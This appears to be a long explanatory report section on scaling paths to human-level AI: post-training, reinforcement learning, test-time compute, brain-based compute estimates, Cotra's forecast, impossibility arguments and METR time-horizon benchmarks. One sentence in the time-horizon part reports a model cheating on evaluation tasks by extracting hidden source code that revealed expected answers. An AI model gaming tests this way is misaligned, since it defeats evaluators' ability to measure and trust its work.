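After this training, a model only continues text. Given an exam question, it may write another exam question. In supervised fine-tuning, developers continue the same next-token training on examples of good answers. Many of the examples for Olmo 3 Think, the version that reasons before it answers, contain long passages of reasoning that other language models wrote. The developers then train the model on pairs of answers to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one.

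Computation at this stage mostly allows repeated attempts. Ettinger and colleagues say the theory of these later stages is less developed, so they ran each stage several times with different settings. For supervised fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours. People also have to decide what counts as a good answer, which the formula for loss does not determine.

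Training a model further on one subject can make it worse at others. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned two models on 40,000 solutions to mathematics problems written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B. Google's Gemma 3 got worse on all the tasks outside mathematics. The other model, a smaller relative of Qwen3-32B, declined less and improved on some tests of knowledge and planning. Cheng and colleagues suggest this was because it was better matched to Qwen3-32B.

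### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs only a way to check answers, not examples of good ones. A program can compare a calculation's result with the known solution or run code on test cases. In a common method, the model writes 16 answers to the same problem and the program gives each a score of 1 or 0. If four are right, the average score is 0.25, so each right answer is 0.75 above the average and each wrong one is 0.25 below it. Training makes the tokens in the right answers more likely and those in the wrong answers less likely, in proportion to these differences.

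If all 16 answers are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. Finding the right setting of 100 switches is difficult for the same reason if only the complete setting earns any score. Reinforcement learning works on language models because training them to predict text has already made them good enough to succeed occasionally.

Most of the computation in reinforcement learning goes into generating answers. In *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, Morrison, Smith and Strubell (2026) measured this for Olmo 3 Think, whose answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens during this stage. Generating them took about eight times as long as the training step that followed. Even so, preference tuning and reinforcement learning together used only about 8% of the GPU time in the final run of the 32-billion-parameter model. Compared with preference tuning alone, reinforcement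 learning raised scores by 8 to 13 points on instruction-following tests and by 5 to 6 points on complex reasoning tests.

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a formula that would do for reinforcement learning what Chinchilla's does for prediction. They used

*R* = *R*₀ + (*A* − *R*₀) / (1 + (*C*_mid/*C*)^*B*),

where *R* is the share of test problems the model solves after *C* units of computation, *R*₀ is its share at the start, and *A* is a ceiling. Half of the possible improvement has arrived when *C* equals *C*_mid. If *B* is 1, ten times *C*_mid brings 91% of the improvement, and another tenfold increase brings 99%.

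Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run on mathematics problems, and it closely predicted the results up to 100,000. More precise arithmetic in the network's last layer raised the estimated ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61, so by their curves, no amount of extra training would have made up for the less precise arithmetic. Many other popular adjustments changed how fast the model approached the ceiling but had little effect on the ceiling itself. Some methods that looked better in short runs were worse in long ones.

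Khatri and colleagues tested their predictions mainly on problems like those in training. In October 2026, Cheng and colleagues tested a wider range of problems. They fitted curves to the first 200 training steps and then continued training to step 350, nearly doubling the computation. The predictions were accurate in mathematics but less reliable for coding and planning. In one of their two runs, performance kept rising in a straight line against the logarithm of computation, while in the other it began to level off. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a straight line for the company's model. Such a line can't continue for long, because no model can solve more than 100% of the problems.

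Researchers also disagree about whether reinforcement learning creates new abilities or only makes a model use its existing ones more often. One test compares success on a single attempt with success on at least one of 1,024 attempts. Cheng and colleagues most often found that training improved single-attempt success but reduced success over 1,024 attempts, especially in mathematics. In those cases, the trained model was more reliable but could no longer solve some problems that the original had solved occasionally. On a planning task called BoxNet, however, one model improved on both measures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on a single attempt and from 34% to 51% over 1,024.

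They also compared the strategies in the answers before and after training. The average number of different strategies per question fell from 3.2 to 2.7, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy missing from the original model's 16 answers to the same question. This is only weak evidence that training created new strategies, because a strategy that the original model used in one answer out of 50 would be missing from a set of 16 answers about 72% of the time. Cheng and colleagues show mathematically that changing how often a model uses its existing strategies could explain both the gains and the losses. Whether training creates new strategies or makes existing ones more common may matter less than it seems for building a human-level machine, since a strategy that appears once in a million answers is of little use until training makes it common.

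People still have to choose the problems, write the checks and decide how to combine training on different subjects. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained separate expert models for areas such as mathematics, coding and following instructions, using supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning for each. DeepSeek then trained a single model to match the experts' predictions on text the single model had written.

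### Computation after training

A trained model can also use more computation on each question, by reasoning for longer or trying several times. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, at least one of *n* attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. So a model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 100 attempts. The right answer then has to be identified. A proof checker or a set of test cases can do this, but without one, all 100 answers may look equally convincing.

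Producing a token takes roughly 2 FLOP per parameter, since it doesn't require computing gradients. A 10,000-token answer from a model of Chinchilla's size would take about 1.4 × 10^15 FLOP, so about 420 million such answers would take as much computation as training the model. At 100 attempts per question, 4.2 million questions would reach that total.

This changes the best size for a model. By the refitted Chinchilla formula, a model with 35 billion parameters trained on about 3.6 trillion tokens would have the same loss as Chinchilla. It would take about 30% more computation to train but only half as much to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for getting the lowest loss from a fixed training budget. Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model was trained on about 170 tokens per parameter. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*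 (2026) argues that the case for training small models longer is stronger when a developer runs the model many times per question, because each run of a larger model takes more computation.

Making a model reason for longer also takes design work. Meta rewarded Muse Spark for correct answers but penalised it for the length of its reasoning. On some tests, including a mathematics competition, the model first improved by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve the problems in far fewer tokens, and then improved further by lengthening its reasoning again. Meta can also run several copies of the model on a problem in parallel, which uses more computation without making the user wait much longer.

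### How much of the gain came from ideas?

The number of FLOP needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen quickly, so computation alone does not explain progress. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites an estimate that algorithmic progress makes training about 3 times as efficient each year, while the computation a dollar buys grows by a factor of only about 1.3. At the first rate, a result that took 9 units of computation two years ago would take 1 today.

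Newer estimates are higher but very uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), from the research organisation Epoch AI, includes a direct check for models that match an earlier model's capabilities with less training computation. The reductions ranged from 2 to 400 times, with a median of about 10 times a year, and the paper calls the method quite unreliable. Meta claims that after nine months of work on its methods, it could match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the training computation. Meta based this comparison on a scaling law that it fitted to small models.

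A few ideas seem to account for most of the earlier progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examines which changes produced an estimated 22,000-fold gain in training efficiency over about ten years. It attributes a factor of 352 to the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older type of network that reads text one token at a time. Better balancing of parameters and tokens contributed a factor of 3.7, and a group of smaller improvements 2.6. These factors multiply to about 3,400, which leaves part of the estimated gain unexplained.

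Rebalancing model size and training data is an unusually clear case of an idea replacing computation. Before 2022, developers followed scaling research suggesting that, with ten times the computation, they should make a model 5.5 times as big and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues traced the error partly to using the same learning-rate schedule for short and long training runs, which made short runs look less effective than they could be. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that correcting the balance had the same effect as multiplying computation by between 1.75 and 4, with the largest gain for the largest models.

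The factor of 352 also depends on scale, because it is extrapolated to the computing budgets of 2023 and the transformer's advantage grows with the budget. The same idea would have helped much less on 1990s computers. Credit therefore can't be divided neatly between ideas and computation, since some of the most valuable ideas are those that make good use of more computation, as one would expect from Sutton's bitter lesson.

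Finding the ideas also takes computation. Morrison and colleagues report that developing the Olmo 3 family used 8.34 million GPU-hours, not counting the generation of training data, and that 82% of this went to experiments, failed runs and searches for good settings. They cite an estimate, based on financial disclosures, that final training runs make up 10% to 23% of research computing at three large AI companies. Researchers choose which experiments to run, but they often can't work out the result in advance, so they try several versions and keep the best.

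The name "brute force" is therefore misleading if it suggests that developers take a fixed method and buy more chips, but it better describes how this route differs from the cognitive-psychology one. The transformer came from engineers working on translation rather than from a theory of how people read, and neither the learning-rate schedule nor the ratio of tokens to parameters depends on a theory of the mind. The models contain a great deal of human knowledge, which they learn from examples. Meta worked with more than 1,000 physicians on training data to improve Muse Spark's answers about health, and the physicians did not have to write a program that reasons like a doctor.

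## How much computation would be enough

Nobody knows how much computation a human-level machine would need, because nobody has built one. Most estimates start from the brain, the only working example. Some give the number of operations per second a computer would need to match a brain. Others multiply that rate by the seconds in a lifetime of learning, which gives about 10^24 FLOP. Still others add up the computation done by all the nervous systems in the evolutionary history that led to people, which gives about 10^41 FLOP.

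### Counting the brain's operations

The roboticist Hans Moravec estimated that a computer could do the job of the retina, the layer of nerve tissue in the eye, with 10^9 calculations a second. Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, reviewed this and other methods for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The whole brain is between a thousand and a million times as big as the retina, depending on whether one compares volume, energy use or the number of neurons or synapses (the connections between neurons). Moravec's figure therefore implies between 10^12 and 10^15 calculations a second for the brain.

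Moravec assumed that the retina only detects edges and motion, but it also anticipates movement, adapts to changes in light and signals when something expected fails to appear. Recent neural networks that predict the retina's output use perhaps 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP per second. Scaling that up to the whole brain gives between 10^16 and 10^20 FLOP per second. These networks may be very inefficient, so they don't show that doing what the brain does requires that much computation.

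Carlsmith put more weight on counting the signals between neurons. The brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. He thought each neuron fires 0.1 to 1 times a second, so 10^13 to 10^15 signals arrive at synapses every second. A simple model needs about 1 FLOP to work out the effect of each signal, and he allowed up to 100 in case that model leaves something out, which gives 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP per second. Working out when each neuron fires takes 100 to a million FLOP per second per neuron, which gives the same range for the whole brain. Carlsmith guessed that learning would also fit within it. He doubted that the brain's other signals, such as chemicals that spread between cells, would add much, because most are slower or less precise.

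Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 FLOP per second is probably enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that a computer would need more than 10^21. Physics gives some support for the higher number. By Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least 3 × 10^−21 joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about 7 × 10^21 bits a second. If the brain erases at least one bit for every FLOP a computer would need, the computer would need no more than about 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider this argument conclusive.

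A computer also needs to store information and move it around, so AI Impacts' *A new approach to predicting brain-computer parity* used a measure of how quickly a machine passes messages through a network. It estimated that the brain performs at 1 to 30 times the level of Sequoia, then the record-holding supercomputer.

All these numbers rest on a limited understanding of the brain. Biologists have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but nobody has built a simulation that behaves like the worm across a wide range of situations. Better recordings might not solve the problem. Carlsmith cites an experiment in which Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated microprocessor. They could observe and change anything in the chip, but the methods did not reveal how the chip's information processing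 was organised.

The estimates are also for an amount of computation that would be enough, and the minimum could be lower. If somebody built a bridge with 100,000 bricks, then that many is enough, but a better engineer might need far fewer.

By 2020, a chip that cost about $10,000 could perform up to 10^14 FLOP per second, so ten of them, costing about $100,000, could reach Carlsmith's central figure of 10^15 FLOP per second. Laboratories did not have a program for human-level AI, but if Carlsmith is right, many could already afford chips that matched the brain's processing power, though perhaps not the memory to go with them.

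### A lifetime of learning

Carlsmith's figure is for running a program, and training one takes far more computation. A person's training is their life so far. Thirty years is about 10^9 seconds, so the computation is

10^15 FLOP per second × 10^9 seconds = 10^24 FLOP.

With Carlsmith's range for the brain, the answer is anywhere from 10^22 to 10^26.

Developers have already passed the central lifetime figure, and even the largest Olmo 3 model roughly matched it. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 20 times the lifetime figure, and that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26, or 500 times. The Grok 4 estimate was the largest published for any model as of September 2025. Yet GPT-4 scored only 27% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test of human-level ability, so a lifetime's worth of computation was not enough with the methods of the time.

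The estimate could still hold if the brain does more computation than Carlsmith thought. At 10^17 FLOP per second, a lifetime of brain computation would exceed what was used to train GPT-4, but not Grok 4. At 10^21, a lifetime would come to 10^30 FLOP, far more than any of these training runs used.

A better explanation is that the comparison leaves out what a baby starts with. Evolution has already organised a baby's brain for seeing, moving and learning to speak, whereas a model starts as random numbers. Models also need far more examples than a baby does. Someone reading 250 words a minute nonstop would take about 30,000 years to read the 5.5 trillion tokens in Olmo's main training stage.

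Passing the lifetime figure shows that the amount of computation needed depends heavily on how well the machine learns and what it starts with. It doesn't show that brute force will fail, but it does make a shortage of computation a less convincing explanation for falling short of human-level AI, since people manage with 10^24 operations if Carlsmith is right.

### Repeating evolution

If developers can't design a good starting point, they could in principle search for one as evolution did. Ajeya Cotra, Carlsmith's colleague at Open Philanthropy, used facts about biology to forecast AI in her 2020 report on "biological anchors". She estimated that such a search would take about 10^41 FLOP, roughly as much computation as three billion human brains would do in a billion years.

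One way to estimate how much computation would be enough is to add up what all nervous systems have performed over the course of evolution. In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander notes that this estimate counts only nematodes, because they are so numerous that all other animals make little difference to the total. He gives the total as 10^45, but nobody can defend an estimate at this scale to within a few orders of magnitude. The figure also leaves out the computation needed to simulate the animals' bodies and environment.

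The 10^41 estimate for evolution may not be an upper limit on the computation needed, even though engineers could select directly for intelligence. Evolution may have produced intelligence on Earth only by luck, and engineers might then need more computation than it used. *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?*, by Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom (2012), examines this serious objection. Intelligent observers can only live on planets where intelligence evolved, so they will find that it evolved on theirs however unlikely that was. Its evolution on Earth is therefore weak evidence about how likely it was.

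Suppose evolution produces intelligence on only one in 10^10 Earth-like planets. Observers on that planet would see their own evolution succeed, just as they would if it succeeded on every planet. But an engineer who reran evolution would need about 10^10 attempts on average to produce intelligence. At 10^41 FLOP per attempt, that comes to 10^51 FLOP.

Shulman and Bostrom consider two kinds of reply, one of which uses evidence from animals that are not our ancestors. Octopuses and crows can solve difficult problems, and their abilities evolved largely separately from ours. People would be here to ask the question even if octopuses were stupid, so clever octopuses are evidence that some steps towards intelligence are not very rare. But they give no evidence of this kind about language, which only people have, or about steps that came before our last common ancestor with octopuses, such as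 the first neurons.

The other reply depends on what people should conclude from their own existence. On one view, their existence is evidence for theories that predict more observers, and therefore for theories on which intelligence evolves easily. On a rival view, people should reason as if they were a random sample of whatever observers there are, so a universe where intelligence evolved on a few lucky planets explains their situation about as well as one where it evolved on many. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that one can answer the objection wholly or partly, depending on which view is right, and philosophers still disagree about that.

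The objection weakens only the case for 10^41 as an upper limit. It doesn't affect the brain or lifetime estimates, because they are based on a brain that already exists, however lucky its origin.

### Cotra's forecast and what went wrong

Cotra gave little weight to either extreme and relied more on estimates in between. These estimates are for training a network that takes about as much computation to run as a brain. The computation needed for training depends on how many examples the network needs and how long each one lasts. Cotra called this length the horizon, meaning how much the network must do before anyone can tell whether it did well. Checking whether it predicted a word correctly is almost instant, but judging its plan for a business might take a year.

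This table shows the effect of the horizon for a network that runs at 10^15 FLOP per second and needs 10^14 examples. These are round numbers chosen for illustration, not Cotra's.

| Horizon | Training computation |
|---|---|
| One second | 10^29 FLOP |
| One hour | 4 × 10^32 FLOP |
| One day | 9 × 10^33 FLOP |
| One year | 3 × 10^36 FLOP |

All of these are far above the lifetime figure, because the network starts without a baby's inherited structure and needs more examples. They are also far below the evolution figure, because the training program can calculate which way to change each parameter, while evolution makes changes at random.

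Cotra combined the estimates into a weighted average and asked when a developer could afford that much computation. She forecast how fast spending would grow, how fast the price of computation would fall, and how far improved methods would reduce the amount needed. This gave a date in the early 2050s. In 2023 Tom Davidson added the possibility that AI would speed up its own development, which brought the date forward to 2043.

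In 2025 John Crox compared these forecasts with Epoch AI's data for 2020 to 2025. Alexander reports that Cotra and Davidson had expected AI training to become about 3.6 times as effective each year, counting both extra computation and better methods. The actual figure was 10.7. Each year developers used about 3.6 times as much computation, and better methods made that computation 3 times as efficient. Cotra was nearly right about spending and prices, but expected efficiency to improve by only about 30% a year.

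Differences in annual growth compound. Effective computation would take about 22 years to grow by a factor of 10^12 if it multiplied by 3.6 each year, but about 12 years if it multiplied by 10.7. When Crox put Epoch AI's numbers into Davidson's model, the forecast date moved to 2030.

Cotra took her figure for efficiency mainly from one paper on networks that classify images. By 2019, the best method needed about 44 times less computation than a 2012 network to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement had halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for human-level AI because researchers couldn't measure progress towards it as directly. Alexander thinks the image task was a poor guide because it had become easy and left less room for improvement than the hardest tasks do. Cotra said she had spent less time on this part of the model than on any other.

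Some critics noticed the weakness early. A blogger known as Nostalgebraist complained that a complicated model could depend on one or two rough guesses, and gave this one as an example. Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, correctly guessed that efficiency would improve faster. He also argued that Cotra's model was overconfident because it used single values for such uncertain quantities. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, objected to the whole method because he expected a new approach to AI to make its calculations irrelevant. Alexander replies that no such change had happened by early 2026, although he thinks Yudkowsky was right to expect AGI before the 2050s.

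*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that Alexander is too generous. It says that estimating how much computation AGI needs is the hard part, and that Cotra got that part badly wrong. Alexander considers her average reasonable, and says that keeping only the estimate for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days would hardly change the forecast.

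Neither side can settle this yet, because nobody can check how much computation a human-level machine needs until someone builds one. Crox checked only how quickly effective computation grew, which anyone can now measure. Alexander is also reassured that a date of 2030 matches current opinion, but agreement with other forecasts is weak evidence, especially when many of the forecasters look at the same trends. The retrospectives make a good case that Cotra's model should have given an earlier date, but they don't show that it had the right estimate of the computation needed.

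### The claim that no feasible amount is enough

All these estimates assume that a feasible amount of computation would be enough. In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to have proved this assumption false for machines that learn from human behaviour. They accept that thinking is a form of computation, so a program with human abilities could exist, but they argue that nobody can find one by learning from examples in a realistic amount of time.

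They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, including those nobody has invented yet. She collects pairs of a situation and something a person might do in it. She then has to find a program *A*, no longer than a given limit, that satisfies

Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ|/|*B*| + ε(*n*).

Here *s* is a situation described in *n* bits, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of behaviours a person might show in that situation. If there are 100 possible behaviours and people might show five of them, a random guess would be right 5% of the time. The program has to beat 5% by a margin ε(*n*), which may be small but may not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Dr. Ingenia doesn't have to succeed every time, but her chance of success may not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n* either.

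The proof uses a result from *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (Hirahara, 2022). Someone receives examples, each a string of bits with a yes-or-no answer, and is promised that either some short, fast program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. They have to work out which is true. Hirahara's work implies that this problem is NP-hard, which means it is at least as hard as every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Most computer scientists believe that no fast method exists for NP-hard problems, though nobody has proved it.

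Suppose Dr. Ingenia had a fast learning method that always worked. She could treat the strings as situations and the answers as behaviours, run the method several times, and test each resulting program on new examples. If one of them did noticeably better than a coin toss, a good program must exist, and if none did, there probably isn't one. This would give her a fast solution to an NP-hard problem. If, as is commonly believed, no such solution exists, her learning method can't exist either.

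van Rooij and colleagues conclude that matching human behaviour would take an astronomical amount of time and data once situations become as complex as real ones. Any system built in the next few decades would, in their view, be a "decoy" that only looks human until someone tests it properly.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, finds a gap in the argument. The proof needs a learning method that works on any examples a fast program could generate, but Dr. Ingenia needs one that works on examples of human behaviour, which are much more orderly. If the situations are chess positions, for example, people nearly always make legal moves. A method could learn human behaviour well and still fail on the artificial examples in Hirahara's problem, so having one wouldn't give her a solution to it.

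Guerzhoy shows that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. Nothing in the mathematics is specific to people, so one could replace human behaviour with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and "prove" that no machine can learn to label them, although neural networks have done so since 2012. One could even "prove" that no machine can learn to tell bright pictures from dark ones.

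The mistake is to infer that one particular case of a problem is hard because the hardest cases are. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (2025) calls this a long-recognised difficulty for the whole field, since NP-hardness concerns the worst case while learning from data usually concerns typical cases. For the same reason, van Rooij and colleagues can't claim that their idealised problem is easier than the real one. Perfect data makes it easier, but having to handle every possible source of examples may make it much harder.

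Arguing that people can follow almost any procedure, including ones designed to be impossible to work out from their results, may not repair the proof. For example, a machine that sees only coded messages, without the key, can't learn to predict them, but it hasn't missed anything interesting about people. The task might be easy if the examples included the key and the working. Guerzhoy also doubts that people can follow every procedure in their heads, because they can't hold enough in memory.

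A repaired proof would also have to account for inductive bias, the built-in tendency of a learning method to prefer some patterns over others. No method is best for all possible data, but a method can be very good for a particular kind, as convolution is for photographs. To prove that machines can't learn human behaviour, someone would have to show that no bias suits that behaviour well enough. Guerzhoy doesn't claim that a suitable bias exists or that anyone will find it, and he agrees with van Rooij and colleagues that nobody has proved AGI inevitable.

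His main objection seems decisive against the proof. Children are also a problem for the broader conclusion, because they learn to behave like people within a few years. If thinking is computation, as van Rooij and colleagues grant, then something that starts with the right biases must be able to learn human behaviour. It may have taken evolution 10^41 FLOP or more to produce those biases, and the theorem doesn't show whether engineers can find good enough ones with less computation.

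The theorem also concerns machines that behave like people, whereas a human-level machine only has to do the same tasks about as well. AlphaZero became better at chess than any person without seeing a human game. A program that learns from whether its answers are correct doesn't need to predict what a person would answer.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) reach a similar conclusion to van Rooij and colleagues with a different argument. They argue that people are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture, whether or not it runs on a computer, and that machines can never act intelligently in open-ended environments that don't settle into stable patterns. If they are right, more computation won't help, because the model it is supposed to find doesn't exist. But people act in such environments all the time without a complete model of them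 or of each other. To rule out a human-level machine, Landgrebe and Smith need to show that it would require a better model than people have.

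## How far brute force has come and what could stop it

Nobody has proved that brute force must fail, so its prospects depend on what brute-force systems can already do and whether developers can keep improving them. Progress has been fastest on tasks that a computer can score. On other work, there is less evidence and the results are much weaker.

### The length of task a model can complete

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of a task by how long it takes a person. It pays skilled specialists to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take when they succeed. It then gives a model six attempts at each task and fits a curve for its chance of success, *P*, on a task that takes a person time *t*:

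*P* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β).

When *t* equals *h*, the model succeeds half the time, so *h* is its 50% time horizon. The constant β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people, so the horizon doesn't measure how long a model works on its own.

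| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Early 2026 | At least 16 hours |

From GPT-4 to Mythos Preview, the horizon grew about 270-fold in three years, so it doubled roughly every four and a half months. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling time of about seven months since 2019 and suggested that growth had sped up in 2024.

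The recent values are very uncertain. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, points out that METR's range for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours. To find a model's limit, METR needs tasks that the model fails, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. METR calls any value above 16 hours unreliable on this set of tasks. METR (2026) also found in June that its horizon estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it counted the model's cheating, such as extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

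On 20 November 2026, METR released an update with longer tasks, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months.

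A model with a horizon of a week can't necessarily replace an employee for a week. METR's original tasks are self-contained and can be scored by a program. The people METR times are new to the task, so they work at a speed closer to a freelancer's than to that of someone who knows the project. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, adds that the tasks involve no other people or programs, seldom require using a limited resource sparingly and rarely penalize mistakes. He also considers the human sample too small and unrepresentative. These are good reasons not to read the horizon as a forecast about jobs, but they don't explain away a 270-fold increase, because the tasks were just as artificial for GPT-4.

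### Mathematics and unfamiliar games

Epoch AI launched FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems, in July 2025, when the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected set of 43 problems. The examiners already know the answer to every problem, so the test leaves out much of a mathematician's work, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

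ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests whether a model can handle unfamiliar tasks. The model plays small games without instructions and has to work out the rules and goal of each by trial and error. People can solve all the games, but the best model at release scored less than 1%.

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September on the foundation's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test and is the same for every company's model. On the same day, it scored 99.9% on a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing what the model keeps in view as it plays. The lower score is better for comparing models, and the higher one for judging what a finished system can do. The network was the same in both tests, so the 37-point gap came from the software around it.

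Neither test measures physical work or continual learning over months. People rely on such learning in most jobs, and GPT-5 scored zero on it in Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

### Work that is hard to score

METR's November update also included tasks that call for judgement. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) links these results to training, because reinforcement learning is harder to apply to tasks like choosing a research direction, where no program can check the answer.

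On 2 November, the research firm SemiAnalysis published GDPx, a test of long professional tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. It allows up to eight hours per task. Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 came first with only 12%, and that every model scored zero in law. Safety filters lowered some scores by blocking parts of the work in biology and cybersecurity. The tasks also came from companies that sell training data, which have a reason to pick tasks models can't yet do. Even so, 12% is far below the 97.6% in mathematics.

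Google and OpenAI have released figures on their own staff's use of AI. The futurist Ramez Naam uses them in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to calculate that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for unclear requests and faulty tools. Extrapolating from benchmarks would give nearly nine hours at OpenAI, which is 33 times as long.

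Some of this gap comes from how people measure time. Naam says an expert who knows the field may be up to ten times faster than the programmers whose work METR times. At that speed, nine benchmark hours are less than one expert hour, and the factor of 33 falls to about 3, which is still a real difference. Naam also finds that from June to October, the horizon on OpenAI's internal work grew much more slowly than METR's trend, which a fixed difference in units can't explain.

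### Chips, power and money

Epoch AI's figures for training Grok 4 and the Olmo 3 run give a rough idea of what further growth would require. Each of Olmo's chips delivered about 2.7 × 10^14 FLOP per second. The table assumes chips of that speed running for 100 days, 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, and a price of $2 per chip-hour. The last column assumes three more years of training computation growing 3.6 times a year, as it did from 2020 to 2025.

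| | A run of Grok 4's size | Three years of growth later |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 2.3 × 10^28 FLOP |
| Chips | 220,000 | 10 million |
| Power | 330 megawatts | 15 gigawatts |
| Cost | $1 billion | $49 billion |

Fifteen gigawatts is about the output of 15 large nuclear reactors. Better chips would reduce all three requirements. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation each year, for instance, the cost falls from $49 billion to about $22 billion. But another three years of the same growth would raise the cost of one training run to about $470 billion, which no company could easily pay. Power may become a problem sooner, since a developer can't build 15 power stations as quickly as it can order chips.

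Reaching such a limit would slow progress but not stop it. If spending stayed flat, cheaper chips and better methods would still multiply effective computation by about 3.9 (1.3 × 3) each year, compared with 10.7 each year from 2020 to 2025. That estimate is probably too high, because researchers need computation to find better methods.

The cost of running models matters too. Opus 5.5 cost an average of $51 per GDPx task and completed 12% of the tasks, so each success cost about $430. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which came second, cost about $150 per success. But prices for a given level of ability are falling fast. OpenAI says GPT-6.2 Astra, launched on 17 November, beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 percentage points on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*.

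### Running out of text

In 2024, Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated that the public internet held about 300 trillion tokens of usable human text, though the true figure could be a third of that or three times as much. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run of Grok 4's size would need about 41 trillion tokens. A run of about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP, close to the last column of the table, would use all 300 trillion. Developers who train smaller models on more text would run out sooner.

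Developers who run short of text can reuse good text, have models write more, or add images and video. They can also rely more on reinforcement learning, which needs no new writing. The shortage would then shift from text to tasks that a program can score, so models would probably become even stronger where they are already strong.

Expanding reinforcement learning has added little to training budgets because it started as a small share of them. If it takes 1% of a budget, a tenfold increase raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes half, the same increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, therefore expected growth in horizons to slow in 2026 or 2027, from about ten times a year. By November, horizons were doubling every 3.6 months, which is also ten times a year, so the slowdown hadn't appeared.

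Longer tasks also make each attempt more expensive. Opus 5.5's attempts on GDPx cost about $50 each on average, so a million would cost about $50 million. An attempt at a month-long project could cost far more than $50 and still produce only one score. Developers can get more scores from each attempt by grading intermediate steps, if someone can define what a good one looks like.

### More agents at once

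A company that can't train a better model can run more copies of the one it has. Naam (2026) argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that extra agents mostly help with speed. They can solve many problems at once, but their advantage on harder problems shrinks quickly and may disappear.

Suppose an agent has a 10% chance of solving each of half the problems on a list and no chance of solving the rest. One agent solves 5% of the list on average, ten working independently solve 33%, and a hundred solve 50%. A million also solve 50%, because copies of the same model fail on the same problems. The agents could do better if they built on one another's partial results instead of working independently.

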